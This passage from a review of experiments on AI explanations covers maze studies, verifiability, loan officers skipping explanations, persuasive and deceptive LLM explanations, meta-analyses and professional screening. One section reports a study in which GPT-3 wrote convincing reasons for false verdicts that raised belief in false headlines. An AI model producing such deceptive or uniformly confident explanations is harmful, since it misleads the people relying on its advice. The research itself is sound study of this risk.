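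When the reward is 10 points, it is better to check an easy explanation, but if only a hard one is available, it is better to accept the advice unread. When the reward is 50 points, accepting the advice unread is the worst choice. Solving an easy puzzle alone takes 0.5 points of effort and is worth 9.0 points, so an explanation can add little.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit. Reading an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, for example, takes about as much effort as reading the passage. Designers can also make blind acceptance less convenient, for instance by making people wait before they see the advice (see "Ways of presenting explanations that help people catch errors").

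### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account by asking 731 people recruited online to solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some groups also saw the AI's route. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Participants practised with feedback but got none during the test, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

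In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the suggestion alone or the suggestion with the route highlighted on the maze. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. An exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy in the large mazes. The results for the small and large mazes matched the account's predictions, but the researchers had also expected a reduction in overreliance in the medium ones.

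Next, 170 new participants saw the route as a written list of turns, such as "left, up, right, up", beside the maze. In medium and large mazes, they followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw highlighted routes. A further exploratory comparison found no difference between written directions and no explanation for any size of maze.

The list contained the same route and mistake as the highlighting, but to find the mistake, a participant had to keep her place in the text while moving through the maze one square per word. This could take nearly as much effort as solving the maze, while accepting the suggestion took none. A list of turns is an especially awkward way to describe a route, so the result doesn't show that words are worse than pictures in general. A sentence such as "The route to exit B crosses the wall beside the exit" would have been quick to check.

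A third, exploratory experiment added two designs for large mazes. In one, the highlighted route stopped at the wall it couldn't cross. In the other, it continued in blue beyond the wall, and nobody in that group followed a wrong suggestion. The groups had only 16 and 15 members. The blue line also left participants little to check, and a real AI system that could mark its own mistakes this reliably could correct them instead.

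To test the effect of reward, the researchers paid 114 people one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents. Highlighted routes again reduced overreliance in large mazes, so the main result held with new participants.

In the last experiment, 76 people could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The credits they gave up measure how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. The stakes were low, as 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

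The cost-benefit account may also explain why the fuller display in the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues barely improved error recovery. To discover that the program had overlooked rain, a participant had to look for weather symbols on the map and then check the chart for each one, which is much of the work of choosing a vehicle unaided. The display made it easy to see why the program preferred one vehicle, but it did not mark where a condition was missing. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments did not measure the effort of checking.

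### What a reader can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier experiments and reaches a similar conclusion. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people and AI systems achieve complementary performance only to the extent that people can use them to verify the recommendation. They think an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for this purpose, though a developer looking for faults in the system may need a faithful one.

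Some researchers compare useful explanations to solutions of computer science problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points share a colour can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. If an AI does the search and shows its solution, a person can quickly accept the right answers and save her effort for the wrong ones. The two can then do better together than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

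Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. All five results where it did showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed complementary performance, and in those three, people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence score achieved it too.

The pattern is striking but may be less clear-cut than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published, and written reasons appear in both groups. The written maze directions are also a difficult case for the theory. A patient reader could use them to verify the exit, but they still made no difference, so verification has to take little effort to be useful.

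How much a reader can verify also depends on the task, as a maze, a medical image and a forecast show.

Suppose an AI recommends an exit from a maze and explains its choice by highlighting a route. If the route is open all the way, the exit is right. If it hits a wall, the reader knows that the explanation is wrong, but she still has to solve the maze to find the right exit. The explanation makes right advice easy to confirm but only partly helps her correct wrong advice.

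Suppose a system analyzes a medical image and recommends a biopsy, with the explanation "There is a 14 mm nodule with an irregular edge in the upper left lung." A radiologist can look there and see whether the nodule exists, but only the biopsy will show whether it is cancer. If the system reports that there is no nodule, she has to search the whole image to confirm it. Someone without her training could not verify either statement. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the system would give the radiologist less to check, since it shows where the system found its evidence but not what the evidence is. Fok and Weld list two image-classification experiments with such maps, and neither showed complementary performance.

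Nobody can check a forecast before the outcome is known. If a patient is forecast to be admitted to hospital again, her doctor can confirm that she has been admitted three times since the spring and that her kidney values are rising, but some patients like her stay well at home. By checking these facts, the doctor could catch a forecast based on another patient's blood test, but not one that gave the right blood test too much weight. One experiment on Fok and Weld's list gave people written reasons for share-price predictions, and it did not show complementary performance either.

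If a bank's policy limits how much debt a loan applicant can have, checking the applicant's debt is enough to verify a refusal. But if the system refuses the loan because it predicts that the applicant will default, that check confirms only one of the system's reasons.

### Declining to see the explanation

The cost-benefit account, as tested in the mazes, assumes that people want to know when the AI is wrong. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied a case where some people had a reason not to look. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their decisions could determine who received real $10,000 loans.

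The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes a study in which an AI had classified one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see this prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it when offered one.

Participants whose bonus depended on loan repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they had been told it could involve race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Chan's registration of the trial, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), gives the example of whether a borrower's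 phone number was odd or even.

Reading an explanation could cost these participants money, because those who learned that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-White or female were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. If they skipped the explanation, they could follow the recommendation without knowing that it was discriminatory. Chan describes this as consistent with wilful ignorance. A shorter or clearer explanation would not solve this problem, because it would only make the unwelcome information easier to understand.

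Wilful ignorance probably explains only part of the avoidance. More than half of the people offered an explanation declined it, while the two pay schemes differed by about 10 points in the condition described above. Many people probably didn't think an explanation was worth reading. Participants in the vehicle experiments likewise left the optional display closed on most missions, although it contained nothing awkward about race or gender.

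A second experiment by Chan shows how people can underestimate what an explanation is worth. Participants had to judge a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. Then they learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

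Once participants knew about the certificate, the explanation was more useful because it could give them much more reason to question the label. If the gap was the reason for the label, they could conclude that the AI had treated a harmless gap as a warning sign; otherwise, the label might still be a good guide. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the logic step by step.

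For an operator, this is a serious mistake. A doctor who knows that a blood sample was taken during an infusion needs to know whether the system relied on that sample, but knowing about the infusion may make her feel that she no longer needs the explanation. People can therefore weigh the drawbacks and benefits of reading an explanation and still skip a useful one, because they misjudge the benefit. Chan planned to recruit the participants online, so professional loan officers might behave differently. The experiments measured whether people wanted to see an explanation, not whether they read it carefully.

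### Right advice with a wrong explanation

In the mazes, the explanation always showed an open route if the suggested exit was right and a route through a wall if it was wrong, so checking the explanation also checked the answer. A language model's answer and explanation are not necessarily both right or both wrong. For example, a bird identification app might correctly name a song sparrow but add "because of the yellow stripe above its eye" when the photograph shows no yellow. A beginner who notices the mistake may reject the right answer, while an experienced birdwatcher can ignore it and recognise the sparrow by its streaked breast.

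Careful checking can therefore reduce accuracy. Suppose an app identifies 100 birds:

| Advice | Explanation | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Matches the photograph | 60 |
| Right | Does not match | 20 |
| Wrong | Does not match | 15 |
| Wrong | Matches the photograph | 5 |

Someone who accepts the advice only when the explanation matches the photograph will accept 65 identifications, 60 of them right, and has to identify the other 35 birds herself. A beginner who gets 40% of those 35 right will have 74 correct answers in total, fewer than the 80 she would get by accepting all the advice. An expert who gets 80% of the 35 right will have 88.

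*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 136 participants of varying expertise identified birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. One group received explanations in words and another received example images. Every participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations, and the explanations also varied in assertiveness.

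Incorrect explanations and participants' expertise both affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. The researchers also compared reliance after correct and incorrect explanations to measure how much the incorrect ones misled people. An experiment that varies only whether the advice is correct would not detect this effect.

"This is clearly a song sparrow" gives a reader no more evidence to check than "This may be a song sparrow". The difference in tone helps only if the system uses the stronger wording when it is more likely to be right. If a model is told to sound confident in every case, readers can't use its tone to judge how likely it is to be right. Participants at all levels of expertise wrote that they wanted the tone to fit how the AI was behaving and the effect on the person deciding.

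### Reasons for false claims

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested explanations written to support wrong answers. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. The recommendation-only group saw just "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and the other group also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

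GPT-3, the most advanced language model available at the time, generated the reasons. The researchers had it complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false statements. They then selected relevant and readable explanations from the several versions it wrote, so participants saw better explanations than the model would have produced on its own.

For news headlines, the estimated effects on the five-point scale were as follows.

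| Wrong verdict on | Effect of the verdict alone | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A false headline | Belief rose by 0.71 | Belief rose by another 0.32 |
| A true headline | Belief fell by 1.72 | Belief fell by another 0.72 |

The verdict alone did more than twice as much damage as the explanations added. These figures come from the roughly 590 participants, about half of the total, who rated headlines.

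The trivia material contains at least one mistake. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange. They also classified the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange to make it easier to find, as deceptive. This does not affect the results for headlines.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers did not preregister the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with bare verdicts.

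People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less likely to be misled by wrong verdicts on headlines, whether or not the verdicts came with explanations. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, but some may have overestimated their knowledge.

Participants noticed some faulty logic. For example, the explanation "The council's leader has often complained about cyclists" could be true without making the false headline "The council will ban cycling in the park" true. When the explanations given for false headlines failed to support the AI's verdict in this way, belief in the headlines was 0.35 points lower than when they supported it. Faulty logic made no significant difference for true headlines that the AI called false.

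### Arguments people check and cues they follow

A reader can treat an explanation as an argument and check it, or take its fluency and detail as a sign that the system is reliable. Readers who check should reject more wrong recommendations while still accepting the right ones. Those who rely on fluency and detail should accept more of both, because a language model can also write fluently about a wrong answer.

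The clearest evidence that people check explanations comes from the large mazes, where highlighted routes reduced overreliance in two separate groups and raised accuracy in the first. If the routes had only made people trust the AI more, they would have followed more of its wrong suggestions. This evidence comes only from low-stakes puzzles whose explanations were always correct when the answer was correct and visibly wrong when it wasn't.

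There is also good evidence that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o's explanations made medical students more accurate when its advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to readers treating the quality of an explanation as a sign of accuracy. The section "What happened when professionals received explanations" covers clinicians.

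It is less certain that competence cues cause this effect. The readers of Danry's false headlines may have thought about the reasons and believed them because they had no way to check the facts. Even a sensible person will change her mind when she hears a false but relevant claim. The effect of faulty logic supports this interpretation, since people who responded only to fluency would not have cared whether the reason supported the verdict. The written maze directions did not increase overreliance, so adding text to a recommendation does not always make people more compliant.

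Danry and colleagues cite psychological research in which even poor explanations changed what people believed and did, an effect that is easier to explain by cues. To separate the two causes in AI advice, researchers would have to vary how competent an explanation sounds while keeping its facts and logic the same. In either case, an operator who cannot verify the facts becomes more confident in the wrong recommendation, and she cannot tell from a well-written explanation that the recommendation is wrong.

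## What explanations add to accuracy in controlled experiments

By 2021, several experiments had found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually far better at the task than the people. In one experiment, people had to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone, at 87%. Anything that made these participants agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

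### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

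About 100 people took part in each condition. Participants who judged reviews learned the right answer after each one and earned an extra bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, a level they could not reach by copying the AI. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. Only the LSAT explanations were written reasons; the review explanations were highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer.

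On the beer reviews, participants who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI alone (84%) or people working alone (82%). Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when one of the researchers picked the highlighted phrases by hand. Every group that had the AI's help, with or without explanations, was more accurate than both the AI alone and people working alone.

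The averages for the beer reviews and LSAT questions combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than the comparison group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews themselves and learned to discount its advice.

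Only 2% of the LSAT participants reported using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, possibly because checking an LSAT explanation means going back to the passage. Some participants instead accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence score was above a threshold, such as 85%.

The researchers also tested explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, participants saw only reasons for the AI's answer, and when it was lower, they also saw reasons for its second choice. This made people less willing to follow doubtful advice but did not significantly improve accuracy.

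### What the meta-analyses compared

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from nine articles that reported people's accuracy on classification tasks. Across eleven comparisons with 999 observations in total, accuracy was on average 0.07 standard deviations higher with explained advice than with unexplained advice. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the difference was not statistically significant.

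In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. On that scale, the effect of 0.07 standard deviations is less than one point, and the interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 3.5. Compared with no AI, explained advice improved accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations, or nearly seven points on the same scale. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the recommendation rather than the explanation.

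Explanations may still matter in a particular experiment even though the average effect, 0.07, is close to zero. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. They counted confidence scores as explanations, so the experiments by Bansal and colleagues had no group with unexplained advice and contributed only to the comparison with unaided people. The 0.07 is therefore separate evidence from the findings of Bansal and colleagues.

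A larger analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It covered 27 articles and compared explained with unexplained AI advice using data from 7,706 participants. The extra gain from explanations was small, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. It made no significant difference whether explanations showed which features mattered, what would have to change for a different prediction, or which other cases were similar. Reasons written by a language model were not among the types compared.

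In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI to whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone by 0.64.

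People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

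Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations. Their evidence is weaker than a comparison with a recommendation-only group in the same experiment, because experiments with and without explanations may also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They also measured how a person and an AI together compared with the better of the two alone, not whether explanations helped people.

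The experiments in this analysis predate most research on explanations by large language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, finds a somewhat larger shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations. This confirms that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, but it does not show what explanations contribute.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and is more hopeful. Participants who received both explanations and feedback on the right answers tended to do better than either people or the AI alone, while those who received explanations without feedback tended to do worse than the better of the two. Feedback may teach people when to rely on an explanation. But Bansal and colleagues gave feedback on the reviews, and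 their participants did just as well without explanations, so the feedback may have helped by itself. The reanalysis calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

### More persuasive explanations

Language models can argue for a prediction mildly or forcefully, depending on the prompt. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Laura Marusich and colleagues tested whether the difference affects people's decisions. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether secondary school students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people in an American census had earned more than a certain amount.

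The researchers used GPT-4o in March 2025 to make the predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Participants saw the prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers used only cases in which the prompts for all three explanation styles produced the same prediction, so the advice did not differ between conditions. Each participant judged 20 cases and received feedback after each one.

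Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the four conditions, although they had expected persuasive explanations to lower it. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. Somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. The result mentioned earlier, that reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, comes from an exploratory analysis.

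The accuracy formula shows why such a change can be hard to detect. If people in a yes-or-no task follow right and wrong recommendations x points more often, their accuracy changes by

p·x − (1 − p)·x = (2p − 1)·x

When an AI is right 70% of the time, following its recommendations five percentage points more often improves people's accuracy by only two points. An experiment with 80 people in each explanation condition can easily miss an effect of that size. The results are evidence against a large benefit, but they don't rule out a small gain or loss.

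The extremely persuasive explanations also made participants take much longer to decide, even though the researchers started the clock only once the whole explanation was on the screen.

*Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment with GPT-4o, in which people identified dog breeds. Participants saw the AI's answer and a heat map of the photograph, with or without a written explanation. The text made people more confident and more likely to accept wrong answers, but did not improve their overall accuracy. Because everyone saw a heat map, the experiment shows the effect of adding text to another kind of explanation, not to a recommendation alone.

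### Explaining the price of a used car

Mishra and colleagues found a small gain. Their 240 participants all had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each judged 16 asking prices with the help of GPT-5.1's overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the verdicts the model reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The table gives the results for the four groups of 60.

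| What participants saw | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| All three verdicts, each explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations improved accuracy by 2.1 points when participants saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they saw all three. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance, which they measure as the share of final decisions that are correct.

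The evidence for this gain is not strong. The gain was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but the two-sided confidence interval reaches zero. The average gain of 2.9 points is also below 3.7 points, the smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect.

Most of the gain came from people accepting correct advice more often: explanations raised agreement with it from 69.9% to 74.6%. Error recovery fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. Explanations increased agreement more for correct advice than for wrong advice, but this difference was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

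Showing the separate verdicts also made people more likely to follow the AI's advice. Agreement with correct advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7%, while error recovery fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The resulting gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. People followed the overall verdict more often when the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, as if each confirmed the other. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

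The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed. Agreement between the verdicts was therefore not a sign of accuracy in this experiment. With real listings, agreement might well make an error less likely, and it would then be sensible to give it some weight.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues obtained very different results on two kinds of task. In their visual puzzles, participants choose the panel that completes a grid of shapes. In the 27-person study described earlier, explanations raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not improve accuracy. The explanations did not help significantly more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. People's confidence in their own first answer seemed to matter more. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident switched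 to its answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident.

A second puzzle study divided 100 students into five groups of 20. The group that worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The other four groups saw AI answers that were right 60% of the time and solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among these four groups were not significant, so adding an explanation, a heat map or a set of probabilities to the AI's answer had no clear benefit.

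Two of the groups reached similar accuracy in different ways. Students who read text explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers but recovered from 16.2% of its errors. Students who saw how probable the AI considered each option agreed with 75.8% of its right answers and recovered from 37.5% of its errors. The accuracy formula gives 57.0% for the first group and 60.5% for the second.

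This does not establish that probabilities are better for catching mistakes. The difference in error recovery across the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The group given text also saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the group given probabilities saw answers from the specialised puzzle-solving network, and one model's errors may have been easier to spot than the other's.

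Probabilities can also help decide when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated the result of using the AI's answer whenever its most probable option led by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. This rule would have given the correct answer to 69.5% of the puzzles. The calculation reused answers from the probability group, and nobody has yet tested the rule on new participants.

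The LSAT experiment divided 80 students into four groups of 20. Every student answered the same ten questions with recommendations from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six.

| What students saw | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
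| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

For the last group, the formula gives

0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475 = 0.535 + 0.190 = 0.725

Seeing ChatGPT-5's explanations with its answers raised students' accuracy by 24 points over seeing the answers alone. Sixteen of those points came from accepting more right answers and eight from correcting more wrong ones. Students who saw the explanations also scored 12.5 points higher than the AI. No group answered the questions without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether this was complementary performance.

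The probabilities did not help. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The researchers got these probabilities by asking the model how confident it was, and did not adjust them to match how often it was right.

The result for error recovery is less certain than the result for accuracy. Each student saw only four wrong recommendations, so each group's rate is based on 80 answers. Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 38, and students with the answer alone corrected 22. The paper also reports the same test statistics for error recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. Separate tests found that the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations was significantly more accurate than every other group.

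The sample limits what the results say about other people. All participants were students with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the researchers had not calculated in advance how many they needed. (The next section, "What happened when professionals received explanations", turns to people who make such decisions for a living.)

### Why the two LSAT experiments disagree

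Explanations made no significant difference to LSAT accuracy in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but they added 24 percentage points in the one by Cohen and colleagues. The AI's accuracy cannot explain this difference, since it was 65% in the first experiment and 60% in the second. If ChatGPT-5, the AI in the second experiment, had been right 65% of the time and the students had behaved in the same way, its explanations would still have added about 24 points.

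Sample size matters more. Each group of 20 gave 200 answers. If these were independent, the margin of error on the 24-point difference would be about nine points either way. The true margin is wider, because some students are better at logic than others. Chance could have exaggerated the gain but is unlikely to have produced all of it. The small number of questions is also a concern, because one unusually clear or confusing explanation of any of the four errors could have changed error recovery considerably.

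The comparison groups also differed, because the one in the 2021 experiment saw a confidence score. This probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, since the students who saw ChatGPT-5's probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answers. How well people did without explanations may matter more. In the 2021 experiment, they outperformed the AI, which left less to gain. Cohen and colleagues' students had more room to improve, as they scored 48.5% and rejected more than a third of the right answers.

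This low score may be partly because some students found the questions hard to read. Cohen and colleagues required their students to have sufficient English but did not test it, whereas Bansal and colleagues admitted only people who had answered two screening questions correctly. If reading was a problem, short explanations in plainer language could have helped students both understand the text and judge the AI's answer.

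The best clue comes from the group that read expert-written explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from the 2021 experiment. These explanations improved accuracy by only seven points. This group came from the same pool of students as the group that read ChatGPT-5's explanations, and both saw the same questions and recommendations. The remaining 17-point gap between the two groups must therefore come from the explanations or from chance.

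The expert-written explanations include a supporting argument for every wrong option, so when the AI was wrong, students read a competent argument for its incorrect answer. Cohen and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing the option and how it relates to the argument in the question.

An invented question shows why this could matter. A passage argues that a new bus lane reduced accidents because fewer happened the following year. The AI wrongly chooses option B, that the author ignores the cost of the lane. A student who doesn't think about the other options might accept a well-written case for B. But if the explanation also describes option D as "pointing out that traffic fell that year for other reasons", she may recognise the real flaw, even though the AI goes on to dismiss D.

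This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to check. It may also explain why text did not help with the visual puzzles. To check a sentence about shapes, a student has to match it to the grid, and Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles until the researchers supplied the numbers.

ChatGPT-5's explanations may also have been better written. Students rated them clearer than the expert-written ones, 4.40 against 3.70 on a five-point scale. Clear writing could help people accept right answers, but it does not explain as easily why they rejected more wrong ones. To separate the effect of clarity from that of comparing options, researchers could have one model write both a case for its own answer and an account of every option, then test them on larger groups with more wrong recommendations. Without such a test, the 24-point gain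 is better evidence that it helps to compare people's options for them than that it helps to add reasons to a recommendation.

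## What happened when professionals received explanations

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who were new to the task. People who screen funding applications or read X-rays at work should spot a bad argument more easily, but they may also have less time to look for one.

### Screening proposals for a health challenge

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues) describes a field experiment in the first round of MIT Solve's 2024 challenge on global health equity. MIT Solve is a platform for social-impact projects that runs yearly competitions with up to $1 million in funding. The 228 participants (72 experts and 156 community screeners) decided which of 48 real proposals were good enough for the next round. Their scoring guide included both factual and subjective criteria.

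The researchers had GPT-4 recommend passing or failing each proposal. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons for it. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analyses 3,002 decisions.

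The 2025 version reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Written reasons made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the latest version finds that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with reasons. In both versions, the reasons added no accuracy. Since the experiment is the same, the different result for people who read the reasons probably comes from the analysis.

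The explanations had their strongest effect when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal. People who read them followed more of these recommendations, including wrong ones, and so rejected more proposals that should have gone through. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version on Okoone's company blog, adds that these people also let through fewer weak proposals. It reports that both groups that saw GPT-4's recommendations agreed with them roughly 75% of the time, while people without AI reached the same verdict as GPT-4 54% of the time. If these figures are right, the recommendations alone account for most of the rise in agreement, and the explanations mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

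Such a shift can do harm even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals deserve to go through. Screeners who see only the recommendations wrongly pass 15 proposals and wrongly reject 8. When they also see reasons, they wrongly pass 10 and wrongly reject 13. They are right 77 times in both cases, but with reasons the competition loses five more good proposals. The next round can still stop a weak proposal, but nobody looks again at a rejected one. In fraud detection, the same shift towards caution might be welcome.

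The effect of GPT-4's reasons varied by criterion. In the earlier version, the reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or a rejection on factual grounds. When it recommended rejection on a matter of opinion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. Screeners can look up whether a proposal meets a factual requirement, but they have to judge whether the idea is original enough.

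Mouse tracking showed that screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they were shown its reasons. They may have found mistakes by looking closely, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for evidence to support their own view. The researchers mention both possibilities, and the click data isn't enough to tell them apart.

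### What counted as a correct decision

Nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have improved anyone's health. According to Okoone, the standard was the judgement of four experts, so a "wrong" rejection is one the panel would not have made. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out.

All three groups faced the same standard, so random mistakes by the panel should not favour one group over another. The panel's strictness matters more. The written reasons led to more rejections, and a stricter panel would count more of these as correct. The finding that reasons increased wrong rejections therefore depends partly on how strict the panel was.

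The panel and GPT-4 might also both favor polished, conventional applications. A screener who backed an unusual project against the advice of both would be marked wrong, even if the project later succeeded. The 2025 version reports "concerning evidence" that written reasons may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. But here too, potential is measured by expert opinion rather than by a project's later success.

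### True statements about a wrong diagnosis

In medicine, specialists can often agree on a diagnosis, which makes it easier to tell when the AI is wrong. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with some information about the patient and a single finding suggested by an AI system, such as pneumonia. The participant judged whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

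Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers had trained their own model on sentences from radiology reports, and it was much more limited than today's general-purpose language models. It chose a finding first and then wrote an explanation for it, so the explanations were post hoc.

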